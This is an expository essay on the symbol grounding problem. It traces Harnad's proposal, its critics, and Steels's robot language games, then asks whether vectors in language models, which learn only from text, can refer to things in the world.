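# The symbol grounding problem and the conversion of neural representations into discrete symbols

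## Symbols, vectors and two questions about meaning

The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how the symbols in a formal system could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem, which belongs to both the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he worried that any meaning a computer's symbols had was "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Much of the AI of that time stored knowledge as symbols, roughly as a logic textbook does. The strongest systems today are neural networks, which compute with vectors, or long lists of numbers. Harnad's problem arises for vectors too. A second problem is whether anyone can convert a vector into a structure of separate symbols, and back again, without losing its meaning.

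### What counts as a symbol system

A simple symbol system might have two marks, a stroke and a plus sign, and one rule: erase any plus sign that stands between strokes and close the gap. The rule turns ||+||| into |||||. A person who had never heard of numbers could apply it, and so could a machine, because it refers only to shapes. Yet if we read each stroke as "one" and the plus sign as addition, the rule always gives the right sum.

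This toy system meets all eight of Harnad's conditions for a symbol system. Its marks are arbitrary physical tokens (dots would work as well as strokes). Explicit rules, which are themselves strings of tokens, govern how the marks are combined and recombined, based purely on their shape. Some tokens are atomic, like the single stroke, and others are composite, like ||+|||. The whole system, including every string and every permitted step, has a systematic interpretation.

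A thermostat does not meet Harnad's criteria for a symbol system. We can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it contains no such rule as an object that one could take apart or combine with another rule. Harnad considered compositeness and systematic interpretation the most important criteria, and concluded that an isolated state cannot be a symbol, even if it seems natural to give it a meaning. In what follows, a symbol is a discrete token of arbitrary shape that rules handle by its shape alone.

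The strokes work just as well whether each stands for a sheep or a kilometre, and nothing in the marks or the rule favours one reading over another.

### From one unit per item to a pattern of numbers

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit holds a number that depends on the weighted sum of the numbers in the units that feed into it, and training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs. The obvious way to make such a network represent things is to give each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation. They argued for distributed representations, in which each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things.

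Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, illustrate the difference between local and distributed representations with six symbols: *mouse*, *cat*, *a*, *catches*, and the two brackets. A local scheme needs six numbers per symbol. *Mouse* is [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0], *cat* is [0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0], and every symbol is equally far from every other. A distributed scheme can use three numbers per symbol, counting its vowels, consonants and non-letters. *Mouse* becomes [3, 2, 0], *cat* [1, 2, 0] and *a* [1, 0, 0], so *mouse* is nearer to *cat* (a distance of 2) than to *a* (about 2.8). These distances reflect only similarity in spelling, but the local scheme captures no similarity at all. However, both brackets become [0, 0, 1], so they can't be told apart from their vectors alone.

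Real networks learn their patterns from data, and the similarities they pick up are far more useful than vowel counts. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning this changes weights that also affect any pattern resembling the chimpanzee pattern, so the network's predictions about gorillas shift without any extra step. An embedding is a vector that represents a word, sentence, image or other item, placed so that related items tend to lie close together.

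### A sentence on its way through a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. The sizes below are for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Anyone can download its weights.

Suppose the input is "Cats chase". A program first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of 201,088 words and word pieces. Assume each word here is one token. At this point a token is just an entry number, as arbitrary as a mark on paper. The model uses that number to look up a row in a large table called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector of 2,880 numbers, whereas a local scheme would need 201,088. The input is now two vectors, one at each position.

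These vectors pass through 24 layers, or stages of calculation, each with two parts. The attention part gives each position a weighted mix of information from that position and the earlier ones. It is the only route by which anything about "Cats" can reach the vector at "chase". The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it finds. Each adds its own output, so that in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with the inputs to each part left out,

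x<sup>l</sup> = x<sup>l−1</sup> + Attn<sup>l</sup> + FFN<sup>l</sup>

where x<sup>l</sup> is the vector after layer *l*. By the end, the vector at "chase" is the row from the table plus 48 additions.

An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. Unlike the token's embedding, it depends on the context. The word "bank" starts from the same row of the embedding table in every text. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), when "water", "mud" and "fish" appear nearby, attention adds information that moves the vector towards the riverbank sense.

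After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a second table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 (scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09). The program draws a token, perhaps "mice", adds it to the text and repeats the process. Ferrone and Zanzotto write that symbols "only survive as input and output". Because the scores come from the final position alone, any information in the sentence that bears on the next word must be in that position's vector of 2,880 numbers.

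### Concepts as directions

The most popular view is that the 2,880 numbers encode concepts as directions in the space of vectors. A single number usually encodes nothing that a person would recognise. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each number in the activation. To find how far an activation extends along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, the activation [3, 1] scores 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction [0.6, 0.8].

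The idea became famous through word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" and adding the difference to "king" gives a vector close to "queen", as if the same step led from male to female in both pairs. This pattern is more regular on some tests than on others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on one collection of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger one.

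Better evidence comes from interventions, experiments that edit a network's internal vector and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In the best-known case, described by Beckmann and Queloz, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was strongly active when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, in other languages or in pictures. When they set its value to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This showed that the model's output depends on the direction, which an analogy test could not have shown. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

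A model needs to represent far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. It can represent them as directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, because a high-dimensional space contains a great many such directions. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, in which a strong value along one direction produces weak values along others.

Not every concept seems to be a direction. Lee and colleagues list models in which the days of the week lie on a circle and numbers on a spiral. They also describe a case that shows why negative results need to be treated with caution. Researchers studied a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, and used a weighted sum of the model's activations to predict whether each piece was black or white. They got 62–75% right. Accuracy rose to 99% when they instead predicted whether a piece was "mine" or "yours"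 from the point of view of the player to move. The information was encoded as a direction, but for a different concept from the one they first looked for.

### Why a plain sum loses word order

If each concept has a direction, the simplest account of a whole activation is that it is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-number vectors. If *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5].

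Now add two more invented vectors, [1.7, 0.4] for *cats* and [0.5, 1.6] for *chase*:

| Sentence | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | [1.7, 0.4] + [0.5, 1.6] + [2.0, −0.3] | [4.2, 1.7] |
| dogs chase cats | [2.0, −0.3] + [0.5, 1.6] + [1.7, 0.4] | [4.2, 1.7] |

Longer vectors, with thousands of numbers, would often let one work out which words went into the sum, but not their order, because addition gives the same result in any order. For the same reason, 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 would get the same vector, as would "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

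One possible fix is to give each combination of word and position its own direction, making *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object* separate concepts. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that this requires far too many concepts. With 201,088 tokens and only ten grammatical positions, there are already more than two million. Superposition partly weakens that objection, since nearly perpendicular directions are plentiful. Their other objection, that the scheme does not capture how the concepts are related, seems harder to answer. Under this scheme, *cats-as-subject* is no more closely related to *cats-as-object* than to *teapot-as-object*, and what a network learned about one would not carry over to the other. Cognitive scientists call the general difficulty the binding problem, and the best-known proposals for solving it represent a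 role and its filler as separate vectors, then combine them.

The example rules out the theory that an activation is only a sum of word concepts. It does not prove that language models confuse the two sentences, because they keep a separate vector for each position and transform the vectors before adding them.

### An old dispute and the two questions

Reorderings of this kind also figured in a long argument about the human mind. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, held that symbol systems were both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Connectionists held that thinking consists of changing patterns of activity in a network. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied that the ability to think one thought brings with it the ability to think related ones. For example, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither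 symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbol system guarantees this because the same tokens recombine under the same rules, but nothing in the networks of the day guaranteed it. Harnad agreed that networks were not symbol systems, though he thought that symbols alone were also severely handicapped, because they lacked grounding. Hinton and colleagues had already rejected the choice between networks and symbols, and presented distributed representations as a way of *implementing* symbolic schemes.

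Networks have since become much better at what Fodor and Pylyshyn said they could not do. Griffiths and colleagues note that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. They still see a gap between networks and people, but consider it smaller than ever. But we cannot tell from a network's good behaviour what kind of code produces it, so two questions about the vectors remain.

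**What makes a symbol or a vector be about something?** Harnad asked this about symbols, using John Searle's Chinese room and the example of a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. For a neural network, the question is what connects an activation to actual cats rather than only to other words and activations. The bridge experiment shows that a certain direction controls what the model writes about the bridge, but whether that is enough to make the direction *about* a steel structure in California depends on one's theory of representation.

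**Can a vector be exchanged for a symbol structure without losing meaning?** Ferrone and Zanzotto make one half of this question testable. Their test encodes a symbolic item *v* as a vector η(*v*), applies a decoder δ, and checks how far δ(η(*v*)) is from *v*. In the vowel-counting scheme, a decoder can only guess which of the two brackets was encoded. The other half of the question is whether a network's activation can be rebuilt from a symbol structure written down for it. How close the copy has to be, and in what respect, depends on what "loss" means.

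Answering one question does not answer the other. A program could encode strings of strokes as vectors and recover every string perfectly, but that would not determine whether a stroke means a sheep or a kilometre. A network connected to a camera might form a vector that does represent the horse in front of it, yet the vector might also hold details of posture and colour that no description in the available symbols captures.

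## Harnad's problem and his proposed solution

### The Chinese room

Harnad started from a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle used it to attack what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* contrasts this with weak AI, the view that computers only simulate thought, as they might simulate the weather.

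Suppose a program can answer any message in Chinese so well that nobody could tell its replies from a Chinese speaker's, even after a lifetime of testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a version in which Searle sits alone in a room and carries out this program by hand. People slip Chinese characters under the door. He matches their shapes against his instructions and sends back the characters the instructions call for. The people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but Searle knows no Chinese and has understood nothing. Since he has done everything the computer does, he concludes that the computer would understand nothing either.

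Many people have objected that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, accepts this objection but thinks the argument still leaves the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not. Harnad took on roughly that task. Searle had also argued that adding cameras and microphones would bring "just more Chinese" into the room, so Harnad's solution needs sensors that deliver something other than symbols.

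### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad gives the example of someone trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one string of characters and finds more characters, which they then have to look up too.

If Chinese is to be the learner's second language, the task is difficult but perhaps possible. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages from not much more. But they already spoke a language and knew about the world, so they could count how often words occurred and guess what people of the time were likely to write about. If Chinese is to be the learner's first language, Harnad thinks the task is impossible, because the learner has nothing to connect any of the characters to. He adds in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. (Language models learn from something more like the whole library, a case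 Harnad took up in *Language Writ Large* (2024).)

A computer that has only symbols is in the same position as the first-language learner. We can read its output as being about horses, but the meaning comes from us, as it does when we read a book about horses. Harnad concluded that thinking cannot consist only of symbol manipulation, since our thoughts have meaning without an outside reader.

The problem is that the interpretation of a system's symbols comes from outside the system. A stroke could stand for a sheep or a kilometre, and two of Harnad's critics, Christiansen and Chater, took the problem to be that symbols have too many possible readings. Harnad (1993) replied in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* that the problem would remain even if someone proved that only one interpretation fitted, because that interpretation would still come from outside.

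Defenders of symbolic AI usually answered that symbols get their meaning when somebody connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought finding the right way was nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. He limited his claim to that problem, and accepted that an automated dictionary can be useful without understanding its entries.

### From icons to names

Harnad's solution begins with two human abilities, discrimination and identification. Discrimination means comparing inputs, such as telling two horses apart or judging how alike they look. We can also categorize a single input, recognizing each animal as a horse and a donkey as something else, which Harnad calls identification.

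Harnad proposes that discrimination relies on iconic representations, which are analog copies of the patterns that objects project onto our senses. An icon of a horse preserves the shape of the horse's image on the retina. To compare two horses, the system superimposes their icons and registers how much they differ.

Icons are useless for identification because there are too many of them, one for each angle and posture, and they blend into one another with no clear boundary between horses and donkeys. The system needs a filter that discards most of the icon and keeps only the invariant features, those that reliably separate horses from anything it might confuse with them. Harnad calls the output of this filter a categorical representation. Some filters may be inborn, but evolution could hardly have supplied one for every category we would need, so we must learn most of them.

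Neither representation means anything yet, any more than the image in a camera does. The system then attaches an arbitrary name, "horse", to the category. The name is still only a response that the system reliably makes when a horse is present. It doesn't mean "this is a horse", because the system has nothing that works like "this" or "is". To express that, according to Harnad, the system must combine names into propositions about which categories belong to which.

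His example is "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". Suppose a child has learned to recognise horses and stripes, has never seen a zebra, and hears this definition before a trip to the zoo. In front of a tiger, her stripe detector responds but her horse detector does not. In front of a pony, only the horse detector responds. At the next enclosure both respond, and she correctly says "zebra". She never learned a zebra detector. The word inherited its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", and she can now use it to define further words. (The Chinese dictionary entry for "zebra" really is "striped horse".)

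The same method works for things nobody could ever see. In 1993 Harnad defined a "peekaboo unicorn" as a horned horse that vanishes whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it. He considered the term as firmly grounded as "zebra", provided all the words in its definition are grounded.

The zebra example depends on the child's horse detector accepting zebras, which it does only because she has never had to tell them from horses. Once she has, the detector should start rejecting zebras, and "horse & stripes" would pick out almost nothing. Harnad did expect later learning to change the features behind a word, and he never insisted that "horse" was one of the elementary symbols. But when the features behind "horse" change, the definitions built on it have to change too, and he gave no mechanism for updating them.

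### The job of neural networks

Harnad assigned neural networks one task, finding the invariant features. The network receives icons along with feedback about their correct names, and learns to sort them. The symbolic part of the system combines the names. By 1993 Harnad was calling networks a placeholder for any mechanism that could do this learning. He cared more about the input, because a network that receives written descriptions of scenes instead of sensory patterns only links symbols to other symbols.

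This arrangement makes his symbols less arbitrary than the strokes and plus signs of a formal system. The shape of the word "horse" is still arbitrary, and "cheval" would do as well. But the word is tied to a detector that responds to horses, however an observer interprets the word, and that constraint carries over to every word defined through it, including "zebra". Harnad accepted that a system constrained in this way might no longer be a formal symbol system, so his grounded names are only partly symbols in the strict sense.

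Harnad's behavioural test of the scheme was whether the system could discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He called the full-scale version the Total Turing Test, because it covers a robot's dealings with objects as well as its conversation. Passing would not prove that the robot meant anything by its words. Harnad wrote in 1993 that grounding and meaning are different, and that either could logically exist without the other. But he bet that a robot able to do everything we can do would have a mind.

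### How few words need direct grounding

If "zebra" can get its grounding from other words, many more words presumably can too. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014, published in a journal in 2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, calculated how many words a person would have to learn by some means other than definition.

The study treated each dictionary as a graph, with words as points and an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. Suppose a dictionary has three entries: *hot* is "not cold", *cold* is "not hot", and *warm* is "between hot and cold". The study ignored function words such as "not" and "between", so the arrows run from *cold* to *hot*, from *hot* to *cold*, and from both to *warm*. A reader who knows none of these words cannot learn them from the dictionary, because *hot* and *cold* are defined only by each other. A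 reader who has learned *hot* by touching a stove can look up *cold*, and then *warm*.

A grounding set is a set of words from which a reader can learn all the others through definitions. A word is definable from a set *U* if every word in its definition either belongs to *U* or is itself definable from *U*, and *U* is a grounding set if every word outside it is definable from it. This is true exactly when *U* contains at least one word from every loop in the graph. A minimal grounding set, or MinSet, is a grounding set of the smallest possible size. The toy dictionary has two MinSets, *hot* by itself and *cold* by itself, while a real dictionary has a huge number.

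To find a MinSet, the researchers first removed every word that appeared in no definition, such as *warm* here. Some of the remaining words then no longer helped to define anything, so they removed those too, repeating this until they could remove no more, and called what was left the Kernel. An earlier paper, *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009), had found the Kernel but not the MinSets, which are much harder to find. The general problem is NP-hard, so it is very unlikely that any method can solve every case without taking exponentially long. An optimisation program found exact answers for the two smaller dictionaries. For the two larger ones, several days of computation gave sets close to the minimum size.

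| Dictionary | Words (first meanings) | Kernel | MinSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

So between 1.3% and 1.5% of the words would be enough in each case. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners, and their editors aimed to define everything with a vocabulary of 2,000 words, though they didn't quite succeed. The MinSets are less than a quarter of that size.

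The study that produced these numbers simplified dictionaries drastically, using only the first meaning of each word and treating each definition as an unordered set of content words. In the toy dictionary, the graph shows that *cold* depends on *hot* but not that they are opposites. A person learning from real definitions would also need grammar, and probably many more than 373 words. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues thought that people almost certainly do not learn one MinSet through their senses and everything else from definitions. But they found that people tend to learn Kernel words earlier and use them more often than other words. This fits the idea that the rest of the vocabulary builds on Kernel words, though the effects were not very big.

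The counts suggest that Harnad's scheme could need few directly grounded words, but they are not evidence of whether his detectors would ground any.

### Whether the training smuggles in meaning

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi thought that Harnad's detectors would not ground symbols. Their paper *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) set out the zero semantical commitment condition. Under this condition, an artificial agent must not start with any built-in meanings, and nobody who already has meanings may supply them from outside. The agent may have sensors, motors and learning algorithms, as long as none of these is itself semantic. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions and concluded that all of them broke the condition.

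One objection to Harnad's solution uses an imaginary robot called PERC, which has a camera and neural networks and is supposed to arrive at the category "quadruped animal". If its designers train it on labelled examples, they choose the examples and the corrections, so the category comes from them. If it looks for patterns without labels, it still needs built-in biases towards some patterns, and a person has to check whether the resulting groups make sense. Letting one particular horse stand for all horses wouldn't help, because if that horse is white, PERC has no way to determine that the category depends on its four legs and not its colour.

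Harnad had already answered a similar objection in 1993. He imagined a world where the only food is mushrooms, some of them slightly poisonous and hard to tell from the others. You eat a few and some make you sick, so you begin to call those "toadstools" and avoid them. Each mistake, whether you eat a toadstool and get a stomach ache or avoid an edible mushroom and miss a meal, helps train the networks that do the sorting, without a teacher. The result also doesn't depend on an interpreter, because a fully capable robot would go on picking out cats when it used the symbol CAT, whether or not anyone else took CAT to mean "cat".

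This reply removes the need for an outside teacher, but it doesn't clearly satisfy the ban on built-in meaning. Poison matters only to a creature that already needs to stay healthy, and Harnad suspected that our stripe detectors were largely inborn. Whether his scheme violates the ban therefore depends on whether a need or a detector counts as a *semantic* resource. Harnad said it was a mistake to assign semantics to a feature detector.

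Müller argues that no solution could meet the condition, including the one Taddeo and Floridi later proposed. In their theory, a simple robot's symbols get "proto-meanings" from internal states that correlate with its actions, such as following a wall. If the robot has a goal, so that some movements count as successes, it breaks the condition, a fault Floridi had found in other people's robots. If it has no goal, it is like a sunflower turning towards the light, and Floridi agreed that this turning has no meaning. Müller adds that plants have goals without any semantics, so building a goal into a robot doesn't by itself give its symbols meaning.

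Müller seems right about this, since a condition that rules out every inborn need would rule out animals and people. It is more reasonable to require only that nobody give the system ready-made categories. The mushroom eater meets this requirement, while a network trained on labelled photographs does not.

### Robots that invent their own words

The AI researcher Luc Steels tried to build robots that would pass it. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, applied much the same standard to earlier work. In the early 1970s a robot called Shakey could obey an order to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid, but its programmers had worked out in advance what "big" and "pyramid" would mean for it. Later robots learned words from examples, but people chose the examples and supplied the language. Steels's robots had to create both their categories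 and their words. In his colour guessing game, each round goes as follows:

1. Two robots walk up to a table of colour samples. One of them, picked at random, becomes the speaker and chooses a sample without revealing it.
2. The speaker looks for a colour category that fits this sample and none of the others. Each category is a region around a prototype colour. If no category works, the speaker creates a new prototype.
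3. The speaker gives its word for the category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima".
4. The hearer finds the category it associates with that word and points to the sample that fits. If the word is new, the round fails, and the hearer uses the feedback to guess what the word meant.
5. After a success, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used.

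The robots used successful words more often, so those words spread. A population of 20 agents sharing robot bodies settled on a common vocabulary and succeeded almost every time, well above chance. Their colour categories also became much more alike than those of agents that only practised telling colours apart and never talked. Steels took the rise in success as his objective test, and said he had an effective solution "if there is ever going to be one".

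Müller objects that the programmers decided what counted as winning, and that it makes no difference to the robots whether anyone finds the right sample. He grants that the game partly models how language works, "but a model of lactation does not produce milk". Searle had made the same comparison with lactation, and Steels replied that some things depend on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Money, for example, went on working when the euro replaced the franc overnight. That is a good reply to someone who thinks meaning needs a brain's biochemistry, but Müller's objection is about goals and doesn't depend on biochemistry.

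The colour game also falls well short of Harnad's own standard. In *Harnad responds*, a reply to another critic, he required a robot's ability to sort, handle and talk about objects to be indistinguishable from a real person's. Naming colour samples is a tiny part of that. The words in the game are also just labels. No robot combines "wabado" with "bolima" to define a third word, as Harnad combined "horse" and "stripes" to define "zebra". Cangelosi's 2011 article, *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, singled out this move from labels to relations between symbols as the part of the problem that most needed research. The colour game doesn't show the limits of Steels's method, though, because he also reported other experiments, including one in which robots developed words for spatial relations and a way to mark whose viewpoint they were using.

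Müller splits the problem into an easy one and a hard one. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning does in behaviour, and he counts Steels's robots among the existing answers to it. The hard problem is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning at all. He thinks this involves conscious experience, and the robots don't address it. Harnad had conceded something similar in 1990, when he wrote that even a robot with all our abilities would not be guaranteed to have subjective meaning, but that it would be as close as we could ever hope to get.

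## Whether vectors learned from text refer to anything

Harnad wanted neural networks to learn categories from sights and sounds. A language model is also a neural network, but it learns from text, so it seems to be in the same position as someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Unlike Harnad's symbols, however, its vectors are not arbitrary. The vector for "cat" ends up near the vector for "dog" because people use the two words in similar contexts.

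Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, pointed out that this still only relates words to other words. So they asked how a vector, which a network handles by arithmetic alone, can refer to something in the world without a person to interpret it. They called this version of Harnad's question the vector grounding problem. The paper circulated for almost three years before a journal published the final version in 2026.

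Harnad doubts that vectors are a new case. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, he replied that vector algebra also manipulates symbols by their shape, and that the numerals could be any marks. With enough paper, Searle in his Chinese room could multiply and add a model's lists of 2,880 numbers without understanding any of the replies he produced. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad adds that Searle could not replace a robot this way, because seeing and grasping depend on physical equipment as well as a program.

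Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models have vectors that refer to things. They don't claim these models understand anything or have minds. On their view, neurons in the visual cortex represent edges even though no neuron knows what an edge is.

### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument on the other side in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the castaways write about, but it learns the statistical patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself.

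Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail eventually, for instance when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often give plausible answers to such questions, which counts against that prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story with castaways who may never notice the change. Their version keeps the intuition that "coconut" refers to nothing when the octopus sends it, and that the castaways supply all the meaning.

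Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the premise that the form of language can be separated from its meaning. People tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and to put words for closely related things close together. The patterns the octopus learns therefore partly reflect patterns in the world. This weakens Bender and Koller's argument but doesn't refute it, because a pattern can carry information about something without referring to it. Bender and Koller also define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate. Someone who accepts that definition can agree that the octopus has plenty of information about coconuts but object that it doesn't intend to talk about them.

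### Five things called grounding

Part of the trouble is that researchers use "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Notion | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Images, sounds or movements that the same system represents |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
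| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a store of knowledge |

They single out referential grounding because each of the other kinds of grounding connects one representation to another. A link from "dog" to a stored image helps only if the image is already about dogs, and the same is true of a link to a database entry or another speaker's word. They make an exception for the few words like "and". The meaning of "and" probably consists entirely of the inferences it permits, such as the step from "P and Q" to "P", so a model could learn all of it from text.

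They class Harnad's solution as sensorimotor grounding and reject it. That seems a little unfair, because Harnad's horse detector has to respond to horses, and a mere link between the word and a picture would not have satisfied him. In his blog post, he agrees that the problem is about connecting words to their referents, so the disagreement is about what produces that connection.

### Two conditions for reference

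Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account from teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories that explain what an internal state is about by what the state is for. They set two conditions.

The first is a causal-informational link. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and a state inside a system must carry information about its object in a similar way, though the chain of causes can be long. This link isn't enough for reference, because every effect carries information about its cause. Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age but don't refer to it. A representation must also be able to be wrong about its object, which tree rings can't be.

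The second condition is a history of selection. A frog has cells that fire when a fly crosses its view, and its tongue then strikes. Frogs with such cells survived because the cells tracked flies, so tracking flies is the cells' function. When they fire at a pellet, they misrepresent it as a fly. Learning can also give states a function within one lifetime, by keeping those that carried useful information. The system also has to use the information, as the frog does when it strikes.

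Coelho Mollo and Millière accept an odd consequence of this account. If an untrained model's random starting weights happened to match a trained model's exactly, the two would behave identically, but only the trained model could refer to things, because nothing had selected the untrained model's states for anything. Even a little training would begin to change that. If the account is right, examining a network's weights and activations cannot settle whether a vector refers, because the answer also depends on how the network got them.

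The conditions may also be too easy to meet. In the comments on a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how a language model differs from a controller that holds a machine at a set level. People also tune the controller's internal states until those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that some simple devices refer, since they don't treat reference as a sign of intelligence. But if simple devices can refer, we learn less about language models from finding that they refer too than it first seems.

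### How a model that has only read might qualify

The causal link is the easier condition to meet. People write about what they see and do, so a model that learns from their writing is indirectly connected to those things. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with our connection to enriched uranium, which most of us can think about even though we have only heard or read about it.

Selection is harder to establish because a model's basic training rewards it for predicting the next token, and a prediction is judged by whether it matches a text. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two ways that a model trained like this could still be connected to the world.

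The first route is fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If judges read pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one, training makes answers like the chosen ones more probable. Internal states that helped the model give true answers persist because they carried information about the facts, so carrying that information becomes their function. The model can still make false statements, but these would count as misrepresentations, like the frog's strike at a pellet.

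The philosopher Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning only marginally adjusts models that were already impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system is impressive is separate from whether it refers, since even a frog's simple fly detector refers.

The second route, which they propose more tentatively, is basic training alone. People can describe one situation in many ways, so a model may predict text more efficiently by encoding the situation than by memorising the sentences. The best evidence comes from the small model trained on Othello moves, whose activations encode each piece as "mine" or "yours". When researchers edited the activations to change one square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model was therefore using this information, and training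 had kept it because it helped predict legal moves.

Coelho Mollo and Millière recognise that Othello is an unusually favourable case because it has fixed rules and a fixed set of pieces. I would add that the moves so far completely determine the position, so tracking the board is equivalent to tracking a complicated pattern in the transcript. A text about a dog doesn't determine the dog in this way. Even in Othello, images seem to help. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained on both moves and pictures of the board predicted moves better and had more robust internal representations.

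### Why a camera or a body is not enough

If either route works, a model can refer to things without a camera or a body, so neither is necessary. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that having a camera or a body isn't sufficient either, because reference depends on the kind of success that training rewards. CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with their captions, connects words to images. But its training rewards only correct matching, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its states the function of tracking anything beyond the match. SayCan joins a language model to a robot. The language model breaks an instruction into steps and the robot carries them out. The language model isn't retrained if the robot drops something, so what its vectors refer to doesn't change.

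In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robotics models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and records of movement. Some internal states in these systems persist because they help the robot bring about a particular result, and Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as a further source of reference.

Their doubt about CLIP is hard to reconcile with their argument from fine-tuning. In both cases, training rewards agreement with a choice that a person made while in contact with the world. If a judge's preference for the truer answer connects a model to the world, it isn't obvious why a caption written by someone looking at a photograph of a dog does not.

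### Harnad: some words need direct grounding

Harnad accepts that people learn most words from other words. He calls this indirect verbal grounding, and contrasts it with direct sensorimotor grounding, the ability to recognise and handle the things a word refers to. "Apple" has direct grounding for anyone who can pick out apples and do things with them. His objection to the vector grounding paper, which he had only skimmed, is that not all words can be grounded indirectly. The dictionary study suggested that around 1,000 words might be enough to define all the others, but a learner has to learn those 1,000 some other way.

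A correspondent suggested to Harnad that language models are like blind people, who know a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad replied that blind people understand these descriptions because they have grounded enough of the words in their own touch, hearing and movement. A language model has no words grounded in this way. The uranium example has the same weakness, because someone who has never seen uranium has probably lifted a piece of metal and felt that it was heavy.

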